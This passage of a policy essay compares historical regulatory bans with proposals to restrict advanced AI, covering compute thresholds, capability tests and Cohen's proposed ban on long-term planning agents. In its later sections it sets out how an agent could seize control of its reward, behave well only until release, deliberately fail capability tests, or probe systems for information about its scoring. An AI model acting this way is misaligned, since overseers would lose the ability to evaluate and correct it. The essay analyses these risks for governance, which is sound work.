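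These restrictions took two main forms. A technology-forcing rule sets a deadline for meeting a standard that no product on the market can meet. A conditional ban has no deadline and ends only when someone demonstrates a solution. Russell's demand that developers prove safety before deployment would work as a conditional ban.

### Car exhaust, 1970 to 1981

In the 1950s, a lawyer for Los Angeles County advised that the county could not require pollution controls on cars until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market" (National Research Council, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006). Carmakers had little reason to perfect a device that would then become compulsory. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls.

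In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. The bill's chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, said industries would "be asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time." Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

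Muskie was exaggerating a little. Engineers already knew the principle of the catalytic converter, in which metals such as platinum help turn the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a version for cars in the 1950s, but the lead then added to petrol ruined the catalyst. Carmakers preferred to adjust their engines, which made cars less pleasant to drive and increased fuel use. By spring 1972 they and their suppliers had tested about 500 cars with various emission controls. Only one had met the 1975 limits, and no car with a company's full proposed system had covered the 50,000 miles for which the law required cars to comply.

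The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforced the act, also had to regulate the oil industry. In 1973 it ordered service stations to offer unleaded petrol so that catalytic converters would keep working. It also delayed the 1975 limits by a year and set weaker interim ones. Even these were strict enough that carmakers fitted catalysts to 83% of 1975 models, up from none in 1974.

More delays followed, and in 1977 Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides.

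| Pollutant | Original requirement | Final requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 90% cut by 1975 | 90% cut by 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 90% cut by 1975 | 90% cut by 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 90% cut by 1976 | about 75% cut by 1981 |

Carmakers met the 1981 limits mainly with three-way catalysts, which treat all three pollutants at once. These work well only if the engine burns about 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight, so manufacturers added oxygen sensors and small computers to control the mixture. The EPA later estimated that the controls cost about $746 per car. By the early 2000s, new cars had equipment that could remove more than 95% of each pollutant.

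### How far the courts let regulators go

The 1970 act let carmakers apply for a one-year suspension if they had tried in good faith and could show that the technology was not available. International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler applied in 1972. Almost every test car had failed, but the EPA refused the applications because it predicted that later cars would pass.

The agency predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its measured emissions after 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. The agency's average factor for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars was 0.80, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used a factor of 2.5. For a car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile after 4,000 miles, the agency would predict 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, below the limit of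 0.41, while the Academy would predict 0.75.

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that regulators could count on technology still in development, but said the EPA had to distinguish "prediction" from "prophecy". Because the companies held the test data, they had to produce it, and they had. The EPA then had to show that its forecast was reliable enough to outweigh the failed tests. The court sent the case back to the EPA rather than ordering a suspension of the emissions standards itself, and the EPA granted one two months later.

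The judges set the standard of proof by comparing the harm from two possible mistakes. The Academy expected a year's delay to add little pollution, whereas wrongly refusing a delay might disrupt an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. The agency had legal power to shut the industry down, but the court wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised".

George Allen, an EPA official, had reasonably argued for keeping the deadline because the agency could relax it later if it proved impossible to meet, but could not recover the time lost to an unnecessary delay. The court replied that a late change would penalize Ford for being ahead of General Motors on catalysts. Cars with stronger controls drove less well, so if the EPA relaxed the limits once production had begun, General Motors could sell better-performing cars because it had done less to comply.

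The Supreme Court went further in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976). Union Electric, a St. Louis electricity company, argued that its three coal plants could not meet Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide at any reasonable cost. The justices unanimously held that the EPA could not reject a state's clean-air plan on those grounds. A state could choose to force companies to develop new technology "or lose a certain industry if attainment is not possible". The opinion also listed several ways for a company to get more time, including state variances, which Union Electric had already received.

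Legislators can therefore require something that industry says is impossible. But an agency that relies on a forecast that the technology will arrive must defend that forecast with evidence.

### Did the deadlines produce inventions?

There is fairly good evidence that limits on car emissions led firms to develop new controls. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, found 2,098 successful US patent applications by firms for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. They rose again around the time Congress tightened the limits in 1990.

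Lee and colleagues used the cost of the required equipment to measure how strict the rules were. Higher costs predicted more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, for both carmakers and their suppliers. The link was stronger in the earlier period, when Congress demanded more. They found that the pattern did not merely follow patenting in car technology generally.

Patents are an imperfect measure of useful invention, and companies may have moved researchers away from other valuable work. The fall in applications after 1975 may mean that companies relaxed because they expected further delays, or that they had already invented most of what they needed. But the timing strongly suggests that the deadlines had some effect.

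The same companies faced a similar rule on crash protection, with much worse results. In 1970, regulators ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. General Motors offered airbags on some models from 1974 to 1976, sold only about 10,000, and then stopped offering them. Chrysler made them standard in its American-built cars in 1988.

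Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, found that patents on car safety also rose when the rules became more expensive to meet. The rule therefore led companies to invent safety technology without making them use all of it. For more than a decade, they left the airbag out of almost every car even though it worked.

David Gerard and Lester Lave, two economists whose work Lee and colleagues discuss, blame weak enforcement. Carmakers needed an act of Congress to delay the exhaust limits for long, but the safety agency could postpone its own rule. Lee and colleagues think Gerard and Lave give too little weight to differences between the technologies. Lee and colleagues also cite a view that customers' growing interest in safety, rather than regulation, brought airbags back. That interest probably helped, but a new federal rule on automatic protection was taking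 effect at the same time.

### Leaded petrol and fire ants

About 90% of American petrol contained lead in the early 1970s. Lead made engines run more smoothly but damaged children's brains. Besides requiring an unleaded grade, the EPA ordered refiners in 1973 to cut the average lead content of all their petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979. *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (McGarity, 1994) calls this partly a "leap of faith", because the agency relied on refiners to find other ways to improve their fuel.

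The energy crisis delayed the limit on lead in petrol until 1982. An exemption for small refiners then created a new business of buying cheap petrol abroad and adding as much lead as the exemption allowed. The Reagan administration considered repealing the rule, but the agency tightened the limit instead after a national health survey showed that lead in people's blood had fallen along with the use of leaded petrol. From 1986 leaded petrol could contain only 0.1 grams of lead per gallon, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

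The pesticide mirex disappeared much faster. The Department of Agriculture sprayed it from the air over hundreds of southern counties to kill imported fire ants. It caused cancer in mice, and a survey found it in the body fat of many people in the treated states. The only other pesticide registered for fire ants was chlordane, which the EPA was also trying to restrict. Officials feared that the ants would spread across the South and Midwest, while environmental lawyers argued that nobody would develop a substitute as long as the government gave mirex away.

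In 1976 the parties agreed to phase out mirex over two years. Before that period ended, four companies had applied to register substitutes. Fire ants remained a nuisance, but the feared invasion had not happened by the time McGarity wrote.

The EPA allowed people to keep using chlordane against termites in houses because it doubted that industry could quickly find a replacement. McGarity thinks this was probably a mistake, since thousands of people were exposed in later years. Waiting for a substitute also harms people, and this harm is easy to overlook because it comes from a product already in use.

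McGarity wants regulators to use such bans more often, and he chose examples that suit his argument. But he thinks a ban is risky when society could not cope if no replacement appeared. Environmentalists wanted to ban the internal combustion engine in the early 1970s, but he notes that neither Congress nor the EPA would take that risk.

### Electric cars and saccharin

In 1990 California's air regulator ordered the seven largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they offered in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. Only battery-powered cars were likely to qualify. General Motors had just shown a promising electric prototype, but the industry said batteries would remain too expensive and give drivers too little range.

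The industry was right about the 1990s. In 1996 the regulator dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002, and carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road. General Motors leased out about 1,100 EV1s, then took them back and destroyed most of them. In 2002 carmakers won a court order against the remaining quota, and the regulator then rewrote the quota to give credit for hybrids and a small number of hydrogen cars.

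California kept a version of its electric car mandate, which would have looked like a failure in 2003, and later raised the targets. By 2024, about a quarter of new cars sold in the state were electric or plug-in hybrids. Much of the improvement in electric cars came from lithium-ion batteries, which companies first sold for consumer electronics in 1991. The mandate kept some engineers working on electric cars and gave later manufacturers a market, but it could not make battery chemistry improve by 1998.

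A proposed American ban on saccharin failed within months. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats that had eaten large amounts of saccharin. The Delaney clause, an American law of 1958, prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, so the FDA proposed a ban. This would have left diabetics and dieters with no low-calorie sweetener, because the FDA had already banned cyclamate, the main alternative, and aspartame was not yet on sale.

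The diet-food industry pointed out that a person would have to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose of saccharin. Congress received many angry letters, and in November 1977 it suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. It repeatedly renewed the suspension. Aspartame went on sale in 1981, but by then researchers had begun to doubt the evidence against saccharin. They eventually concluded that it caused the tumours through a process specific to rats. The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991, and Congress removed the label in 2000.

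People defended saccharin because they used it every day and could not replace it. They happened to be right about the risk, but they would probably have reacted in much the same way if it had been dangerous, so their resistance was not evidence that it was safe.

### Bans that wait for proof

California's 1976 nuclear law is the closest precedent for a ban on advanced AI that lasts until developers can demonstrate control. It bars new fission plants until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. The law also sets conditions on reprocessing and storing used fuel. It exempted certain plants, including Diablo Canyon, which opened in 1985 and now produces just under 9% of the electricity generated in the state.

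The utility Pacific Gas and Electric challenged California's law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so a state ban based on radiation safety would probably have failed. But states may decide whether a plant makes economic sense, and the court accepted California's argument that a plant without a disposal site for its waste could bring large and unpredictable costs.

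The ban still stands. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) reported in June that the energy commission had never made the required finding. Federal law required the government to begin accepting used fuel by 1998, but the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada stalled. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) described a new bill to let the state approve reactor designs that federal regulators had licensed since 2005. ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported that by May legislators had amended the bill to call instead for a study of what advanced reactors could contribute. The governor signed that version at the end of September.

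*Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) found that lawmakers were now much less worried about used fuel than about meeting the state's clean electricity goals. New Jersey has gone further by replacing a similar 1973 condition, which the governor's office called a standard "that cannot be met", with a requirement for safe storage (Bloomberg Government, *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*). Nobody had solved the disposal problem in either state, but politicians had come to want the electricity more.

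California's condition was a poor incentive because the companies that wanted to build reactors could not satisfy it. They could design a better reactor, but only the federal government could open a permanent repository, and it lost nothing if California built no plants. The ban's effect on electricity supply is harder to judge. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, largely because of cost, so California might have built few even without the ban.

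Wisconsin's 1998 "prove it first" law set a condition that companies could at least try to meet before mining sulphide ores, which can release acid and metals into water for decades. An applicant had to point to a similar mine in the United States or Canada that had operated for at least ten years without polluting water, and to one that had been closed for at least ten years without causing such pollution. The state would then review the proposed mine as usual.

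No company obtained a permit under this law. Supporters of the law said this proved their point, since the industry could not produce convincing examples of clean mines. Mining companies said the test kept out modern methods, because a technique introduced in 2000 could not have a ten-year record after closure until well after 2010. Wisconsin repealed the law in 2017, and the repeal took effect the following year. Supporters of the repeal emphasised jobs and argued that the state's ordinary permits would protect the water.

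Wisconsin could ask for a track record because other places had mines operating. If a mine in Ontario polluted a river, Wisconsin's water would still be clean. A country that waits to see what happens when others build a superintelligence isn't protected in this way, because a loss of control abroad could affect it too.

### Asbestos and the legal tests for missing alternatives

In 1989, after ten years of preparation, the EPA banned asbestos from most products, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later. Asbestos insulated buildings and lined brakes, and its fibres caused cancer and lung disease. The agency had given manufacturers seven years to phase it out. Some products had no good substitute, but the agency expected the ban to encourage companies to find one.

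In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that a ban could lead to innovation. But the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on chemicals, required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave enough protection. The EPA had gone almost directly to a ban, the strictest option. The court held that the agency had to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and work out the costs and benefits of each step before reaching a ban.

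The judges also faulted the EPA for neglecting the dangers of substitutes. Less effective brakes, for example, might kill more people in crashes than asbestos would have killed through cancer. The EPA had offered to consider waivers where no substitute existed. The court said this improperly made companies prove they needed the product, when the law required the agency to justify the ban.

Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016 and added a procedure for missing substitutes. The EPA may now exempt a particular use of a chemical for a limited time if one of these conditions applies:

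- The use is critical or essential, and no safer alternative is technically and economically feasible.
- The restriction would seriously disrupt the economy, national security or critical infrastructure.
- The use is substantially better for health, the environment or public safety than the available alternatives.

The agency must set a time limit and can require precautions in the meantime. In 2024 it banned the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. It gave the chlorine plants that relied on it five to twelve years to convert, depending on how many plants each company had to change.

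The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, puts more of the burden on companies. Once a substance on the EU's authorisation list passes its cut-off date, nobody may use it without permission. For the most hazardous substances, an applicant generally has to show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists. Permission comes with a review date, so the company must make its case again later.

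In 2016 the European Commission allowed a company to keep selling two lead-based pigments, although Sweden argued that other manufacturers already sold safer ones. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2019 because the Commission had approved the sales while still uncertain whether alternatives existed. The Commission appealed and lost in 2021.

These procedures would transfer only partly to AI. A regulator could permit a powerful model for a limited time if it did something valuable that no safer system could do, such as designing a vaccine during an epidemic. The time limit would give developers a reason to keep looking for a safer system. But a REACH applicant has to compare benefits with risks, and nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control of a powerful model. The lack of an alternative is also weak evidence that a product is worth having. A company could truthfully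 claim it for almost any frontier model, because no safer way to build one exists.

### What separated success from retreat

Restrictions seem to have worked better when regulators could measure the result, there was a promising technical route, companies believed the rules would be enforced, and losing the product would have been tolerable. The table compares seven of the cases.

| Restriction | Measurable result? | Promising route in view? | Did enforcement hold? | Loss if the product vanished | Outcome |
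|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, 1970 | Yes | Yes, catalysts | Mostly, with delays | Enormous | Success about five years late |
| Leaded petrol, 1973 | Yes | Yes, other refining methods | Mostly, with delays | Large | Success over two decades |
| Mirex, 1976 | Yes | Partly, other pesticides | Yes | Small | Substitutes within two years |
| Electric cars, 1990 | Yes | Yes, but batteries were poor | No | None, since petrol cars stayed on sale | Retreat, then growth much later |
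| Saccharin, 1977 | Yes | Yes, aspartame | No | Small for the economy, large for users | Congress suspended the ban |
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Partly | Yes, but outside the industry's control | Yes | Moderate | Ban still in force |
| Sulphide mines in Wisconsin, 1998 | Yes | Disputed | Until 2017 | Small for the state | Repeal |

Being able to check compliance was probably necessary for a rule to succeed, but it was not enough. Inspectors could easily check whether a car had an exhaust pipe or a drink contained saccharin, and both rules still failed. Progress toward a technical solution mattered more. In 1972 at least one test car met the exhaust limits, while in 1990 no affordable battery came close to what drivers wanted.

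Whether a restriction succeeds does not depend only on how easily people could do without the product. The United States could not have done without new cars, but the exhaust rule worked because the EPA and Congress relaxed it in stages while keeping the limits strict enough to require catalysts. Saccharin mattered little to the economy, but the Delaney clause gave the FDA no option between banning and permitting it. Regulators with only those two options will usually fail to restrict a popular product.

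These seven cases are more useful for suggesting what could go wrong with an AI rule than for predicting whether one would succeed. They are too few to establish a general pattern in regulation, and people remember them because something notable happened. The table leaves out rules that legislators never passed because they looked hopeless. It also suffers from hindsight, since a technical route is easy to call promising once it has worked, and the verdicts depend on when they are made, as the electric-car mandate shows.

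### How advanced AI compares

The basic requirements Russell proposed to the Senate, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves, could resemble the exhaust limits. Developers could work towards a lower failure rate, as carmakers worked towards fewer grams of pollutant per mile. There is no such measure for lasting control of a superintelligence, so developers could not tell how close they were to complying.

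The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that engineers have shown to be feasible in an experiment or pilot project, even if nobody sells the technology yet. Assistance games and Scientist AI have not reached that stage for highly capable systems. A law requiring proof of control by 2030 would be considerably more demanding than the Clean Air Act was, and the *International Harvester* court would probably have treated a forecast of success as prophecy.

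Enforcement would be more credible against future models than existing ones. Regulators could not realistically have closed the car industry in 1975, and they would have similar trouble withdrawing AI systems that hospitals and businesses use every day. This is a reason to act before people depend on a system. A threat to block a model may also become less credible as rivals release similar ones.

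A regulator would also face Ford's problem. Suppose one company delays a model for a year to build better safeguards while its competitors lobby for a weaker rule. If the regulator gives in at the last minute, the careful company loses a year of sales and its competitors learn to wait. Weaker interim limits that still require real changes, as in 1975, would reduce this risk, but they are hard to design for AI until somebody knows which changes are progress toward controlling it.

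The possibility of a permanent mistake strengthens the case for restricting AI. The court in *International Harvester* leaned towards the carmakers because another year of exhaust would do little lasting harm. The same reasoning would favour a restriction if a wrongly approved AI system could permanently take power from people. The strength of that argument depends on how likely this outcome is, which experts disagree about widely, and on the benefits people would lose while they waited. Those losses could continue for a long time. The ban California's legislators passed in 1976 has lasted fifty years, though they did not plan for it to. The FDA took fourteen years to withdraw its proposal to ban a sweetener that turned out to be harmless.

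A conditional ban on advanced AI would therefore need a condition that developers can meet through their own work. It would also need an official who must rule on their evidence by a fixed date and can approve a limited trial when the evidence is promising but incomplete. California's nuclear law has none of these features. Wisconsin's law let companies submit evidence but required a track record that a new method could not have.

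## How could a rule single out the dangerous methods?

A conditional ban must also define what it bans, and no available definition picks out dangerous AI accurately. Regulators can measure training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but it is a weak guide to danger and gets weaker each year. The clearest proposal to forbid a method would ban agents trained to plan over long periods. It comes closer to the source of the danger, but most leading agents of 2026 probably fit its definition. The most workable rule would probably have regulators use compute to decide which developers to inspect, then examine how those developers train their models.

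| Target | What an inspector would check | Wrongly caught | Missed | How to avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip records and training logs | Large models that only make predictions | Smaller models that reason for longer | Train on a bigger model's answers |
| Measured capability | Tests of hacking, biology and similar skills | Tools that defenders need | Abilities that appear after release | Train the model to fail the tests |
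| System design | Training code and rewards | Safe agents that plan ahead | Planning added by other software | Split a long task into short ones |
| Training practices | What feeds into each stage of training | Some safety research | Dangers with other causes | Have staff approve AI work without reading it |
| Outcomes | Forecasts of harm, or harm itself | Models condemned by a poor forecast | Harm nobody foresaw | Dispute the forecast |

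### Training compute

Under the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This brings extra duties rather than a ban. Some treaty proposals would prohibit training above a fixed amount of computation, and the caps listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousandfold difference.

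Counting operations is mostly arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would do 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days. An inspector could check the developer's logs against its chip purchases and electricity bills.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time because training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a developer will need only 10<sup>25</sup>/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> operations for the same ability after *t* years.

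Estimates of *g* vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that work out to roughly 3 to 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with a probable range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a weighted average that is higher still.

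| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 60× (MIRI) | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

Even if efficiency only tripled each year, after three years a developer could train the dangerous model with one twenty-seventh of the permitted compute. The 60-fold rate can hardly last three years, because a single chip could then do in about 32 hours the work that needed a large data centre at the start.

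Small developers may also benefit less than the table implies. By one earlier estimate, training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. They found that much of the rest came from methods that help more as runs get larger. A company training with just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations would still get most of that benefit.

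The threshold can also become too low. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a threshold that singled out the most advanced models in 2023 soon covers many ordinary ones. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should therefore rise over time, while one meant to cover models with a given dangerous ability should fall. The AI Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but as of April the Commission had not committed to doing so.

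Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the training compute. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the EU's compute total includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. To catch distillation fully, a regulator would also have to count the teacher's training. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on controlling advanced AI, suggests counting every earlier calculation that could have changed the model's output.

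Training totals also leave out inference, the computation a model does when it answers. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. None of the three threshold regimes Ansari examined, in the EU, the United States and Britain, counts inference.

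Compute can still be a useful first filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues. Regulators would use it to find models that need a closer look, and use other evidence to decide what each developer must do. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* adds that the biggest spenders will usually reach a dangerous ability first, so overseeing them gives everyone else some warning. A ban based on compute alone would be much harder to defend, because it would stop Bengio's Scientist AI as soon as the Predictor became large enough to guard frontier agents.

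### Measured capability

A rule could instead apply to any model that can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. The AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model by its abilities, even if its training used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

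A capability threshold remains useful as methods become more efficient, but a regulator can apply it only once the model exists. Tests also miss abilities that people add later. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that extra tools and supporting software could give a model dangerous abilities. It also reports that researchers had removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. A test of hacking skill does not distinguish an attacker's tool from one a hospital needs to find security holes in its own network.

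### The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed banning what they call long-term planning agents. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast that September, Cohen defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

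The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to succeed at long tasks. Cohen's short argument is that a very advanced agent of this kind will be good at maximising its reward, and that maximising reward for certain means removing anyone who might interrupt it. In an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, he set out the assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent can form and test hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can.
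2. It gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the way reward reaches it.
4. Trying such interference is not extremely costly.
5. Some course of action would let it defeat human control.

Suppose an agent receives a point each time its supervisor enters "1" on a keyboard. Its experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that it should do good work and that it should make a "1" arrive. The agent could find out which is right with a simple experiment on the keyboard. If the second is right, the agent would earn fewer points by doing good work than by taking over the keyboard and keeping everyone away from it.

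Training may not produce an agent that pursues reward at all. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever habits came before it, much as a dog trained with biscuits may come to enjoy fetching itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face for clues about their scoring are some evidence for Cohen's view, but they were only trying to pass particular tasks, a much less ambitious goal than securing maximum reward forever.

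Cohen and his co-authors also argue that tests cannot establish whether a sufficiently capable agent is safe. According to *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), the press release for the article, such tests are likely to be "either dangerous or uninformative". If testers give the agent a real opportunity to escape, it may take it. If the opportunity is fake and the agent notices, it has a strong incentive to behave well until release. Cohen said on the podcast that a testing method could work for years, with hundreds of papers supporting it, and then fail on the first agent that recognized the test.

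This is a good reason not to rely on a passed test. A failed test is still informative, because an agent that tries to escape from a fake network has shown that it would try to escape from a real one. Testers could therefore use such tests to reject systems, but not to approve them.

They conclude that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them (quoted in CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, 2024). They count an agent as dangerously capable if its training used enough resources for it to "potentially exhibit" dangerous capabilities (quoted in Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, 2025), so the regulator doesn't have to show that the agent has them. Cohen would lift the ban on agents that researchers learn to verify as safe, but nobody has yet worked out what the verification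 would consist of.

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. Text from a perfect imitator of human writing would advance a goal no better than a person's text would, however much the system computes. He has also designed a reinforcement learner, Boxed Myopic AI, that might also be allowed. It works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward within the current session, which ends before the door opens. Influencing the world outside therefore would not increase its reward. A business might find such a system inconvenient.

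The ban would also catch systems that might be safe. Cohen accepts this and says research could reduce the number, but that "we can't wait to regulate" until the boundary is exact. The ban would probably cover Russell's preferred design, the assistance-game machine. A capable one would make long plans to satisfy a person's preferences, which fits the definition, so it would have to wait for the same verification as any other covered system. Bengio's Predictor would be exempt because it does not plan, but the ban would cover any agent built on top of it.

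### Do the agents of 2026 fit the definition?

Most leading agents probably fit the definition of a long-term planning agent, but whether the ban would stop them depends on where a regulator sets the capability limit. In 2024, Cohen said chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because most of their ability came from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training frontier models, and researchers are extending it to longer tasks. For example, *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) studies ways to train language-model agents on long tasks in simulated environments.

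As a result, agents can finish longer tasks. The evaluator METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses these measurements and reports that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown almost sevenfold a year. The ability to finish long tasks matters because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out, any plan to take control from people would probably be complex and slow.

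A company's lawyer could still contest the definition. It does not specify how long a "long time horizon" is, and an agent may finish in an hour what takes a person a week. The lawyer could also argue that nobody built an algorithm that compares plans, because the company designed a text predictor and later rewarded it for finished work. That argument looks weak if the reward depends on the final result of a long task, because the training then favours whatever plans lead to that result. But a statute would need to specify the horizon and explicitly cover this kind of training.

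The ban would then depend on the second test, dangerous capability. Cohen suggested a compute limit of 10 to the "20 something" operations, or perhaps the "30 something". A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> might stop the next generation of leading agents. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach a limit of 10<sup>30</sup> about six years after reaching 10<sup>26</sup>. The authors did not think any 2024 system was dangerous enough to ban, and said it was very hard to predict when one would be.

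Developers could try to get round the definition. For example, they could train an agent on short tasks but have another model score each one by how much it helps a distant goal. The agent would then learn to serve that goal even though each task was short. An inspector who checked only task length would miss this, so the rule would also have to cover how developers calculate the score.

A developer could also take an exempt imitator and add a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. Cohen thinks this might unlock abilities that the imitator had but did not use. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* addresses this by separately capping training after the first stage at 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

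Other software can also do the planning. It might use a language model to generate thousands of possible next steps, then search through the combinations and choose the best. The whole system would meet Cohen's definition, but its training records might look normal. Osogami would therefore regulate how many actions an agent may take without human approval. If experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow *T*, and they would continue raising the limit one action at a time on the same condition.

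An inspector could check this limit from an agent's logs, but small increases in risk add up. If each extra action raised the chance of disaster by at most one in a million, 100,000 extra actions could raise it by as much as 10 percentage points. The count is also easy to manipulate, because one action can start a program that performs thousands, and agents that each stay within the limit can pass work to one another.

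### Training practices

Regulators can write a rule against a specific training practice without a theory of which systems are dangerous. Two practices stand out because they would make it harder for people to notice and correct a problem: training that hides a model's reasoning, and letting models improve their successors.

Readable reasoning is useful to regulators as well as developers, and Ansari includes it among seven tools for verifying what deployed models do. In 2025 several dozen researchers, including some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged developers to consider how their decisions affect its readability. A narrow rule would require developers to follow Google's policy of not penalising written reasoning, and would also bar them from rewarding it. An inspector could check which text reaches the scoring program. The rule would need an exception for harmless training,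 such as teaching a model not to repeat private information in its reasoning.

But a model can lose readable reasoning without breaking that rule. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding better-looking answers may change the reasoning too. More capable models also need to write down less of their reasoning. A wider rule could ban designs that pass strings of numbers between steps where today's models write words. That would prevent a sudden loss of readability, but all networks do some calculation they never write down, and legislators would have to decide how much to allow. The narrow rule seems worth having because it places little burden on developers, even though it may protect readability for only a few years.

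The case for limiting self-improvement is that AI systems could speed up AI research until people could no longer follow it. In a 2024 statement from a meeting in Beijing, Bengio, Russell and other scientists called for a red line against AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The difficulty is deciding how much human involvement is enough.

Tadepalli's model of AI research helps with this. Research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so tasks only people can do hold back the rest. If AI does a share *α* of the tasks, and people alone could produce an amount *L* of research, then total output can never exceed

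*L* × (1 − *α*)<sup>−1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

where *σ* measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61, research could go at most about 6 times as fast as people alone could manage if they kept half the tasks. If they kept a tenth, the ceiling would be about 370 times. So a law that merely required "a human in the loop" might barely slow anything down.

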